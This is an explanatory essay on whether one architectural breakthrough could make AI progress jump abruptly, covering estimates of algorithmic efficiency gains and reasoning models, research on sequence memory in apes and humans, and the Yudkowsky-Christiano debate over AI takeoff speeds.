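Tian and colleagues tested their prediction on a model with 17.5 billion weights that used only 0.85 billion of them for each token. After training on the same trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion weights, which had used more than seven times as much compute. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) found that letting the router send some tokens to experts that do nothing saves more compute, again with larger benefits at larger scales.

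The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction, since estimates at around 10^20 operations differ by a factor of more than five. An influential 2022 study concluded that the advantage disappears in large models, but Krajewski and colleagues trace that result to a fixed amount of training text, which left the larger models short of data. In theory, the gain may also not grow. According to *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), adding experts under some conditions mainly changes the constants in the scaling law, not the exponents. Savings in training may also not carry over to use. *The qs Inequality* (2026) finds that moving data between chips and memory can cancel the savings when the model is run, and suggests training with experts and then teaching a dense model to imitate the result.

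### How much everything else has added

If a few inventions produced most of the measured progress, the rest of the field's work should add up to surprisingly little. Byrnes tried to estimate how much, by sorting the improvements into five groups:

- The core learning algorithm has improved by perhaps 10 times since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe. Mixture of experts makes up 2 or 3 times of this.
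- New techniques let models handle long inputs without running out of memory. Byrnes thinks these are probably very important but can't put a number on them.
- Engineers keep adapting software to new chips and larger clusters. This takes constant effort but has a ceiling, because no chip can be busy more than 100 percent of the time.
- Better training data raises performance, especially text written by experts and text generated by stronger models.
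- Some changes give models new abilities in ways that efficiency does not capture, such as training in reasoning, the use of tools and the ability to process images.

As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account was plausible and did not measure them separately.

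This is far below the 2025 estimate of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed that improvements in algorithms and efficiency amounted to a gain of about 4 times a year. Byrnes reads that as implying at least 3,000 times over seven years, and suspects double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips, use them less efficiently in its larger cluster, and then have engineers fix the inefficiency. Counting the fix as algorithmic progress and the extra chips as growth in compute would count part of the gain twice. Several readers replied that Amodei had described the current rate, and that the rate may have been lower in earlier years.

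Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. He raised his estimate from 3–5 times to about 10 times after readers criticised the first version. One reader listed 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the training algorithm Muon, which the reader estimated at about 2 times. Gundlach replied that the study deliberately stopped in 2023.

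Estimates that include better data are much higher. In his Epoch AI post, Anson Ho guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50 times. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, but he doesn't think their designs differ enough to explain such a gap. Much of the difference may come from data, including text generated by larger models. An early example of learning from a larger model is DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, measuring how quickly the least compute needed to match an existing capability score has fallen.

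| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm since 2018, without the transformer and Chinchilla | about 1.3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Designs and training recipes from 2012 to 2023, compared with an LSTM | about 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction error from 2012 to 2023 | about 2.8 times |
| Amodei | Algorithms and efficiency, as of 2025 | about 4 times |
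| Anson Ho | All training, including better data | about 10 times |
| MIRI | Matching a capability score that an earlier model had reached | about 60 times |

Whether the transformer was a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense also depends on the rate of progress assumed. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a 77-fold gain equals a little over four years of progress, well short of the ten that AI Impacts required. At Byrnes's 30 percent a year, it equals almost 17 years. The right comparison is the rate before 2017, but data from those years are sparse.

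### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Its advance came mainly from a new stage of training rather than a new network design. The developer starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and gives it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, including the intermediate steps, and software checks the final answers. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning, and the model learns to spend longer on a problem before it answers.

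The method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. If a model solves a problem once in ten tries, 16 attempts will include at least one success about 81 percent of the time. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, all 16 attempts will almost always fail, and training has no success to reinforce. Forethought reports that small models gain less from this kind of training and stop improving sooner. It therefore thinks the method probably depends on scale, although no experiment has established how the gain changes with compute. Forethought also says the method probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years.

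Ho and Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated that leap as a compute-equivalent gain. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o, o1's probable predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a set of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several benchmarks and models, their central estimate was around 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than their predecessors.

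The estimate mixes spending on training with spending on use. A reasoning model does better partly because it writes more before answering, which adds to the cost of each use. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they assumed was the same model with reasoning training added. They credited about half the gain to training and half to longer thinking. But even with extended thinking switched off, the newer model wrote two or three times as much as the older one, so some of the gain they credited to training may come from longer answers.

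The gain also varies too much from task to task for a single multiplier to describe it. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning helped a great deal with competition mathematics but hardly at all with creative writing or working out where a photograph was taken. This may be partly because a computer can check a mathematical answer more easily than a story.

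A more basic difficulty is that the compute-equivalent gain has a value only if the old method could eventually catch up. Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain may be undefined when an algorithm stops improving, since no finite amount of compute would then be enough. Ho and Berg warn that even where a curve suggests the old method would catch up, there may not be enough text for the required training run. If that text did not exist, the new training method achieved something that no company could have bought with more chips, even if the gain is reported as tenfold.

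Progress did speed up at around the same time. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' scores on its combined index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizon also began to rise about 40 percent faster in October 2024. Epoch AI links the timing to reasoning models and the laboratories' growing use of reinforcement learning. Even if those changes explain all of the acceleration, the data show faster improvement over many months rather than a single step.

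## What separates human minds from those of other apes

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans, but no other ape has mastered a human language or built on its ancestors' inventions for thousands of years. If a single change to an ape's brain produced that difference, it would be a precedent in nature for an architectural breakthrough in AI. Some researchers think humans simply have more of what every ape has, while others think humans have a mental part that no other ape has.

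### More of the same brain

The simplest account is that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, only larger. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 420 grams and a human's about 1,350. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, the best-known defender of this account, counts the neurons in whole brains and finds that humans have about as many as expected for a primate brain of that size.

*Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) describes how the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, follows the same scaling rules as a monkey's. Grey matter, which contains the local networks of neurons, grows almost in proportion to brain volume. White matter, the long fibres that connect distant regions, grows as brain volume to the power of 1.24, so a brain ten times larger has about 17 times as much. White matter makes up 9 percent of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35 percent of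 a human's, which is the highest share of any primate but fits the scaling rule. The cortex also consists largely of small repeated circuits, and evolution seems mainly to have added more of them. Humans have wider circuits in parts of the prefrontal cortex, but Hofman considers this difference minor compared with the growth of the cortex as a whole.

These measurements make a large new brain structure unlikely, although they could miss a small change in wiring. They also don't explain how a brain three times as large produces language. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, object that nobody has shown how adding neurons or connections creates a new way of thinking. In their view, extra neurons benefit an animal only if its ways of learning give it something to store in them.

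In a related account from 2024, Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argue that humans can process more information than other animals, and that this general capacity lets people learn richer structures in every domain. A difference in the amount of capacity could therefore look like a difference in the kind of mind. For example, to understand "The dog that the cat scratched ran away", a listener has to keep the dog in mind while working out what the cat did. An animal with slightly too little memory would fail at every such sentence, even if its memory worked the same way as a human's.

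### A new operation or a new way of cooperating

Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed in 2002 that only humans have recursion, the ability to put a structure inside another structure of the same kind. Chomsky and Robert Berwick later described the underlying operation, Merge, as very simple. It joins two items into one, and the result can be joined to something else. "Red" and "boat" make "red boat", which can then become part of "sank the red boat", and so on without limit. This is the clearest proposal that a single new component separates human minds from those of other apes. In one version, a mutation affecting a mechanism for navigation, social life or arithmetic produced language abruptly and in its final form. Poliva, in *From Mimicry to Language*, calls that version controversial and cites counter-arguments by Steven Pinker and Ray Jackendoff.

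The main challenge from animal research came in 2022, when two crows learned to peck brackets on a screen in nested order, such as { ( ) }, and then did the same with new combinations. But the crows may not have needed recursion, according to a reanalysis described in *Sequences and animal intelligence* (Lind and Jon-And, 2025). The closing brackets had boxes around them, so the birds could learn not to start with those. They had also learned which closing bracket follows each opening one, and never to peck the same symbol twice, so after three pecks only the correct symbol remained.

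Kanzi, a bonobo that learned to communicate with symbols and understood some spoken English, provides evidence in the other direction. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* reports that he could tell "Put the tomato in the oil" from "Put some oil in the tomato", but struggled with requests such as "Fetch the tomato and the oil", in which two nouns form a single group. We would expect this from an animal that notices word order but cannot combine words into larger units, though the evidence comes from only one ape.

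Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that other apes lack the ability to reason about relations. Many animals can learn to match a cup with an identical cup. They find it much harder to match a pair of identical cups with a pair of identical shoes, because the pairs share only the relation of sameness. However, preschool children also find this hard. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, cite experiments in which four-year-olds passed after practising a simpler matching task, without any verbal instructions. Children who had failed may therefore have been able to see the relations but not realised that they mattered, and the same could be true of some animals.

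The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that the difference is social. Humans form shared goals, attend to things together and learn from one another's intentions, which makes teaching and cumulative culture possible. The best-known evidence comes from 16 tasks that Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and a group of children aged two and a half. Ten tasks tested physical skills, such as tracking hidden food or choosing a tool, and six tested social skills. *The lemur baseline* (Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler, 2020) recounts that children and chimpanzees did similarly well on the physical tasks, but the children did better on the social ones, especially when a person showed them how to solve a problem.

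This result counts against a general increase in mental capacity, because a child of that age already has a much larger brain than an adult chimpanzee and should have done better on the physical tasks too. It is weaker evidence for a special social faculty, because the demonstrator was human, so the children learned from a member of their own species and the apes did not.

Later studies raised doubts about what the tasks can detect. Monkeys did about as well as great apes overall, and chimpanzees beat long-tailed macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use. Fichtel and colleagues then tested three species of lemur, including mouse lemurs, whose brains are 1.6 cubic centimetres in volume, compared with 368 for chimpanzees. The lemurs did worse than monkeys and apes on physical tasks but matched them on the social tasks the team could compare. Either brain size matters less than most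 researchers assumed, or the tasks are too coarse to show what a larger brain adds.

### Remembering which came first

Under the sequence hypothesis, a much smaller change explains more. Jon-And and Lind (2025), in *Animals can't talk like humans do*, describe this change as a uniquely human ability to recognise and remember the exact order of events. Order matters in language ("killer whale" and "whale killer" mean different things), in arithmetic (3 − 5 is not 5 − 3) and in action (someone opening a door must turn the handle before pushing). If other animals do not store the order of arbitrary events, they cannot use it later, however well they reason.

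The hypothesis concerns arbitrary sequences for which evolution has not prepared the animal. Animals can respond to order in other cases. A dog salivates at a bell that comes before food and ignores one that comes after, and songbirds learn elaborate songs. But the dog needs only to remember what preceded the food, and birds have specialised mechanisms for song.

Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, propose that animals rely on fading traces instead. While a stimulus is present, the strength of its trace, m, rises towards 1. After the stimulus ends, m falls towards 0:

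dm/dt = r_up · (1 − m) while the stimulus is present

dm/dt = −r_down · m after it ends

The two constants set how fast the trace builds up and fades. Suppose a pigeon sees a green light and then a red one, and the green trace halves during the red light. The pigeon ends with a green trace of 0.5 and a red trace of 1. Its memory doesn't record the order directly, but the weaker green trace is a clue that green came earlier. A faithful memory would record each colour's position in the sequence.

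The table shows the distance between the lists of numbers that represent the sequences in each kind of memory. The trace values are illustrative.

| Sequence | Final traces (green, red) | Distance from green-red in trace memory | Distance from green-red in faithful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-red | 0.5, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red-red | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Red-green | 1, 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Green-green | 1, 0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

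An animal that relies on traces should therefore find green-red hardest to tell from red-red, easier to tell from red-green, and easiest to tell from green-green. Pigeons and dogs show this pattern. Such an animal should also confuse green-red with red-green more often when the green light lasts much longer than the red one, because the green light's trace is still strong at the end. In one experiment where chance accuracy was 16 percent, pigeons reached about 50 percent after 7,000 trials when both stimuli lasted equally long, but only about 25 percent after 9,000 trials when the first lasted eight times as long as the second.

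Ghirlanda and colleagues collected 108 such experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. Rats can learn to distinguish two single stimuli in 10 to 50 trials but may need thousands to distinguish two sequences. In the green-red task, pigeons took 1,000 trials per sequence to reach 85 percent accuracy, while people passed 95 percent within 25. The trace model predicted the animals' responses with an average error of 5.9 percentage points across 68 data sets. The team fitted the rates of build-up and fading separately for each experiment, which makes a close match easier to get.

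Its predictions for new sequences are more impressive. Zebra finches learned to respond to the sound patterns ABA and BAB but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. When tested on new sequences, they mostly ignored ABBA, which fits the rule "same sound at both ends", and responded to ABAB, which breaks it. Traces explain this, because the first sound has largely faded by the end of the sequence. ABBA therefore resembles BBA, which the birds had learned to ignore, and ABAB resembles BAB, which they had learned to respond to.

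In 2017, the evidence still had two gaps. First, the people in these experiments could have put the sequence into words, such as "blue, then yellow", so language might explain their memory for sequences rather than result from it. Ghirlanda and colleagues answer that words like "first" and "before" require a sense of order, but accept that language and sequence memory may strengthen each other as children grow up. Second, they had found no comparable experiments with apes.

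### Tests on bonobos, chimpanzees and children

*A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023) filled the second gap. Four bonobos, including Kanzi, watched a touchscreen turn one colour for a second and then, after a short pause, the same colour or another one. Pressing the left button earned food after one sequence, such as blue-yellow, and pressing the right button did so after the other three. The bonobos completed 2,370 trials on average. In the last 120, they were right between 46 and 52 percent of the time on each kind of sequence, when guessing would give 50. Five students reached about 79 percent in 22 trials.

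Kanzi was right 61 to 63 percent of the time over the whole experiment, so he may have learned something. That is far below human performance and worse than the pigeons, which eventually learned a similar task. Each bonobo saw the left-button sequence around 1,200 times. Their memory for order is unlikely to be worse than a pigeon's, so something else in the procedure probably held them back.

In a further test, Kanzi and another bonobo had to remember a single coloured square. They chose correctly 85 to 88 percent of the time with no delay, but only 53 to 55 percent after ten seconds. People can manage a similar task without errors after two days. This difference fits the sequence hypothesis, but a general difference in memory capacity would explain it equally well. The researchers also varied how long each of two pictures stayed on the screen, expecting a longer display to leave a stronger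 trace and attract more choices. Display time had no clear effect, so the experiment could not show whether bonobos rely on traces.

Reindl and colleagues think that such tasks conflate two abilities, since an animal has to work out that the order matters and then remember it. People may guess at once that the order matters because they grow up with songs, recipes and school tests. The team therefore built a task with a physical reason for the order. One member, Amanda Seed, had also co-written a 2021 review that found no uniquely human trait able to explain the whole difference.

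An experimenter put a ball of paper towel and a reward into an opaque tube. If the paper went in first, it blocked the tube and caught the reward. If the reward went in first, it fell through into a closed box. The participant could point to the tube or take a smaller reward elsewhere. In the causal version, the experimenter turned the tube upside down and the reward fell out. In the other version, the same order of actions predicted the reward, but the experimenter took it from a separate box.

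Three chimpanzees finished the 300 planned trials of the causal version, and none had passed by then. One of them, Masindi, passed after 324 trials. No chimpanzee finished the other version, so we can't tell whether the causal link helped Masindi. Still, Masindi's result shows that a chimpanzee can learn a two-step sequence much faster than the bonobos' failure would suggest. The monkeys never reached the test, mostly because they failed the training.

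The human results were clearer. Adults were right 81 percent of the time with the causal link and 69 percent without it. Children aged 3 to 11 were right 78 percent of the time with the link and 52 percent without it. Without the link, children did not improve between the ages of 3 and 10. The 3-year-olds found both versions equally hard, children aged 4 to 10 did better with the link, and the 11-year-olds did about as well without it as with it.

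Those children's results cast doubt on inferring a missing memory from failure at an arbitrary task. A six-year-old knows that "the dog chased the cat" differs from "the cat chased the dog", and so can remember order, but may still fail the task. The comparison with apes is limited, though, because the children had only 18 trials, including training, and might have succeeded with a few hundred.

In a reply, *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) point out that apes and monkeys struggled even with the new task, and that one chimpanzee's success does not refute their hypothesis because an animal with only trace memory could eventually pass. A better test would compare how hard different pairs are to tell apart. An animal with only trace memory should distinguish AB from A easily, AB from BA less easily, and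 AB from B with the most difficulty, whereas an animal with faithful memory should find all three about equally easy. Reindl and colleagues agree that they have not refuted the hypothesis. They argue that the evidence so far is too narrow to support it, and that the gap is real but smaller than earlier experiments implied.

The newest experiment tests whether animals that have learned an order use it to interpret ambiguous shapes. In *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity*, Antoun, Murugan and colleagues (2026) trained two macaques and Kanzi to touch a rounded shape, then a squared one, then a pointed one. They then replaced one shape with a blend of two types. When people touch a blend of rounded and squared first, in the rounded shape's place, they later tend to classify it as rounded. Readers use order in a similar way when they take "book" as a verb in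 "book a place" and a noun in "place a book". The animals showed no such tendency, although they had learned to order and classify the shapes. Two of the three showed a small effect in the opposite direction.

This difference concerns how animals use order more than whether they can store it. Macaques and a bonobo that touch three shapes in turn need not remember the whole sequence, because the shapes in front of them can prompt each step. Antoun and colleagues also can't rule out that people silently named the shapes as they touched them. The finding is suggestive at best because the study tested only three animals.

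### From order to language and plans

If remembering order is so useful, why would other animals lack it? Jon-And, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence representation as an early step in the evolution of language*, answer that it makes learning too slow. An animal that can perceive n different stimuli and responds only to the latest one has n situations to learn about. If it considers the last ℓ stimuli in order, it may have n^ℓ. Their model estimates the number of good decisions in a lifetime as

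U = f · [T − τN · (1 − (1 − 1/(τN))^T)]

where T is the number of learning opportunities, N is the number of situations, τ is the number of experiences needed to learn one response, and f is the share of situations in which the remembered stimuli contain enough information for a good decision.

Suppose an animal can encounter 20 different stimuli, has 10,000 opportunities to respond, and needs ten experiences to learn each response. The latest stimulus is enough to choose the right response in half of all cases, and the last two are enough in three quarters. An animal that uses only the latest stimulus has 20 situations to learn and makes about 4,900 good decisions. One that remembers the last two has 400 situations to learn and makes about 4,750, because the slower learning slightly outweighs the benefit of better information. Real animals encounter far more than 20 stimuli. In a simulation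 with 500, a learner that used only the latest stimulus reached 75 percent accuracy after about 5,000 trials, while one that used the last two needed more than 80,000.

With trace memory, a bird can keep hunting a bug that has just disappeared under a rock without learning a separate response for every possible sequence of sights. In the simulations, trace memory usually beat faithful memory, even when the useful information was several steps in the past, but it failed when the same stimuli in a different order (AB and BA) required different responses.

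Jon-And and colleagues then tried a more flexible memory, which stores the sequence ABC as a whole, the shorter sequences AB and BC, and each item separately. The learner can discover which of these matter and ignore the rest, so it recognises AB wherever it occurs. This memory learned much faster than the rigid kind. When a quarter of the useful information was in the order of events, it also outperformed trace memory, but only after a long period of learning. The researchers suggest that early humans met both conditions, because they made tools in steps and had long childhoods. Language and culture would then have added more ordered information and made a still longer childhood worthwhile.

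The step to language depends on treating a stored sequence as a single item. Someone who has stored "killer whale" as a unit can use it in "the killer whale escaped" and then use that sentence in a longer one. Nested structure then comes from using sequence memory repeatedly, without a separate operation like Merge. A plan is also an ordered series of actions, and learning a recipe by watching someone requires remembering what they did first. So one change in memory could support language, planning and cumulative culture.

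The simulations show when the benefits of such a memory would outweigh its drawbacks. They do not show that it leads to language, because the learners only decided whether to respond to short sequences of abstract stimuli and never acquired a grammar or made a plan.

Lind and Jon-And argue that animals without faithful sequence memory perform long series of actions by chaining, in which each action leads to a situation that prompts the next. A gull that has found food in a crisp packet comes to value the sight of a packet, and then learns actions that bring one into view. Chaining can be slow, because the number of possible series grows quickly with their length. With ten possible actions, finding one rewarding series of three takes about 1,000 random attempts, and finding a rewarding series of ten takes about 10 billion. Young wild chimpanzees take nearly four years to combine the five basic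 actions needed to crack a nut with stones.

In a companion article on what they call a sequence bottleneck, Lind and Jon-And extended the argument, concluding that animals cannot simulate events in their minds. *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck* (2025) objects that there is overwhelming evidence of such simulation in mammals and birds, including maps in the brain that predict what comes next and brain activity during sleep. The same dispute arises over studies of foresight in apes. If the objection is right, the hypothesis might still explain why animals lack language, but it would explain less about planning.

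### A new part or a different setting

Jon-And and colleagues describe sequence memory as a new kind of sensitivity that evolved in humans, a small change with large effects. Lotem and Halpern think the gap between humans and other apes could arise without any new mechanism. In their model, the brains of humans and other animals join items that occur together into chunks. Each encounter strengthens a chunk, which fades between encounters and becomes permanent only if its strength passes a threshold.

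Suppose that each encounter with a pattern adds 1 unit of strength, that 0.1 units fade every minute, and that the pattern becomes permanent at 4 units. A pattern that recurs every five minutes becomes permanent in 30 to 40 minutes, while one that recurs every hour never does. With slower fading or a lower threshold, the same brain would keep many more patterns. But most combinations are accidents, and an animal that remembered all of them would be swamped by useless and misleading chunks. Natural selection would therefore adjust these settings to suit how each species lives. If a human ancestor needed to distinguish ABC from ACB, changes to the settings could have led it to store them separately, using a process that other apes already had.

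## Does human evolution show that one change can be enough?

Whether early humans gained a new kind of memory or only a new setting for an old one, the change looks small beside what followed. Some researchers therefore treat human evolution as evidence that a single invention could transform AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards.
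2. The two species have brains with the same general plan, although the human brain is about three times as large.
3. Humans have achieved vastly more. They farm, write and have been to the Moon.
4. A small change in a brain's design can therefore bring a very large gain in ability.
5. AI developers may come across a similarly small change, and AI would then improve just as abruptly.

Hardly anyone disputes the facts in steps 1 to 3, but people disagree about whether a change in the brain produced the gain by itself, and whether developing AI is enough like natural selection for the same thing to happen again.

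### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that better algorithms in the brain mattered more than its size. Natural selection can change an organ's size quickly. If *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had needed only a larger brain to become human, that should have taken much less time. The human brain also uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, so as it became more efficient, it could have shrunk to save food. It grew instead, which suggests that each improvement in how it worked made extra brain tissue more valuable.

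This reasoning is indirect and doesn't identify any new algorithm. Yudkowsky also notes that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which could have slowed evolution even if humans needed only a bigger brain.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a written debate with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argued for gradual progress (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). This time Yudkowsky stressed the breadth of human ability. Building a nuclear power plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, none of which helped our ancestors to survive. Natural selection favoured people who could chip handaxes and outwit one another, yet much the same brains later learned all three subjects. Since evolution had added only a modest number of genes, he concluded that a small addition to a mind can make it far more general. He also argued that a mind just short of the human one may achieve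 very little by comparison. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain technology that humans have, but less than 10 percent of the impact on the world.

Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), also notes that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. This is weak evidence for an architectural breakthrough, because growth past some threshold may have been enough to make the difference without any new design.

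### A uniform cortex and a small genome

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes describes the human cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He believes that the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which begins with random connections and learns nearly everything from experience. The same brain design has produced farming, science and computers. People who try a new kind of remote-controlled robot get better at operating it within hours, with no change to that design. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but no simulation based on them comes close to matching the real cortex. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm exists that AI researchers have not found.

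The size of the genome suggests that this algorithm has a short description. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. The brain has around 100 trillion connections. Even if every letter described the brain, there would be only one bit for about every 16,000 connections. Genes cannot encode the connections individually, so they must contain rules for growing a brain and for learning.

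Researchers have not settled how uniform the cortex is, and *How uniform is the neocortex?* treats it as an open question. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes offers four lines of evidence for his view, including data from newborns, but says he isn't sure whether that view is mainstream. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador puts more weight on what animals know at birth. He told Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where he works, that human infants have circuits already primed to learn language.

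Zador's group has also shown that a small genome could hold ready-made skills. The team built an algorithm that compresses the information in a neural network, much as a genome might compress a brain. Before any training, the resulting network recognised images almost as well as leading systems, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory reports. A short genome could therefore encode either one general learning algorithm or many specialised abilities in compressed form.

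The genome's small size also doesn't show that AI lacks the algorithm, since the program that defines and trains a transformer is far shorter. The genome argument establishes that a compact recipe for a human mind exists, but not how much that recipe differs from the ones now used in AI or how hard it is to find.

### What natural selection rewarded

Christiano published his main reply in 2018, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes it at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that chimpanzees gain little from being better at technology, science or building on other chimpanzees' knowledge, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could have gone unused for millions of years. The abilities improved fast once our ancestors' way of life began to reward them. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems all along, so they should adopt a simple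 and powerful change soon after it becomes possible, and usefulness should rise more steadily.

Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions of units. That jump depends on a long period of neglect that a normal company would avoid. Alexander thinks the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight in forecasts of AI.

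AI Impacts points out that if Christiano is right, someone aiming for human-like success should be able to make an agent with a chimpanzee-sized brain that resembles a human but is somewhat less capable. Language models offer some rough support for this. With 1.5 billion weights, GPT-2 wrote mostly grammatical English, while chimpanzees, whose brains have thousands of times as many connections, have never produced a grammar. A weight isn't equivalent to a connection between neurons, and GPT-2 was trained on far more text than any animal could read, but the comparison suggests that a network trained to produce grammatical language doesn't need to be especially large.

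Yudkowsky answered that different circumstances do not make progress smooth by default. Evolution did find a small addition with very wide effects, so such additions exist. He accepted that AI might take a different path, because GPT-3 already covered many subjects by learning shallow patterns from a great deal of text. But in 2021 he rated it less deeply general than a chimpanzee. GPT-3's successors have since improved over several years and can now prove famous theorems. That fits Christiano's picture of usefulness rising through many versions better than a long wait for one missing idea. A further addition could still exist, and the remaining weaknesses of today's models are the place to look for it.

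### Could developers overlook a simple change?

Ngo divided Christiano's reply into two claims. He gave a probability of about 50 percent to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and about 30 percent to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems.

Ngo's doubts about developers come partly from history. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple neural networks, the field largely dismissed neural networks for years. Ngo also suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee. Researchers now have humans as an example to copy, but they still understand little about how human intelligence works.

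A developer may also know what is missing but have no way to train for it. A training algorithm can improve only what affects its score, just as natural selection could improve only what affected survival and reproduction. If laboratories train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope the results carry over to other work, they may neglect an important ability, much as evolution did. In that case, we would expect the uneven progress seen in 2026, with large gains in mathematics and coding and smaller ones in tasks that require judgment.

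The effect of overlooking an idea depends on how ideas and computing power combine. If a good idea mainly saves compute, steady growth in compute will make up for its absence and smooth out progress. If the idea makes each unit of compute more productive, discovering it late will cause a larger jump because there will be more hardware to use it on. Ngo guessed that AI had moved from the first situation to the second. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support his guess, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of training compute.

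Byrnes gives examples of simple, valuable inventions that people could have made years earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He concedes that such cases are rare where large profits are at stake. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize, and suggested that the proof might turn out to be simple. That example no longer supports his argument, because the 2026 proof is enormous. However, computer-checked proofs are much longer than ordinary ones, and somebody may yet find a short one.

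### Passing on what one generation learned

In another reply, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) accepts that the human leap was abrupt but denies that AI can repeat it. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, general increase in an AI's abilities. He attributes the human leap to culture. In other species, he argues, what an animal learns dies with it and only genes reach the next generation, but humans found a way to pass on part of what they learn.

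Pope estimates how much difference this made. A brain that adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion adjustments, while evolution makes one adjustment per generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. This figure is very rough, because an adjustment in a brain is not equivalent to a generation of natural selection. But if it were a hundred times too high, culture would still advance about a thousand times as fast.

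On this account, humans leapt ahead because they stopped wasting nearly everything each generation had learned. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their compute into one large training run, and the model learns from what people have already written. They do train each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that reusing earlier training would add little, because each leading model uses far more compute than the one before. If each used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about 11 percent as much as the newest.

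He still thinks AI could improve very quickly if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out their own training data. He expects either process to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did.

The weak point in Pope's account is his claim that other species lack a way to pass on what they learn. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their elders, and many songbirds learn their songs from adults. If being able to pass on learning were enough, other species should have advanced rapidly too.

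Copying errors may explain why they did not. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for an average of

1 / (1 − p)

generations. That is 2 generations at 50 percent, 10 at 90 percent, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. Ngo cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on this effect, in which a small improvement in copying allows much faster accumulation. Our ancestors could have become better at copying by small steps and seen the benefits rise steeply, much as a small gain in reliability makes a 100-step task possible. Pope's account would then survive in a modified form, with a better channel in place of a new one.

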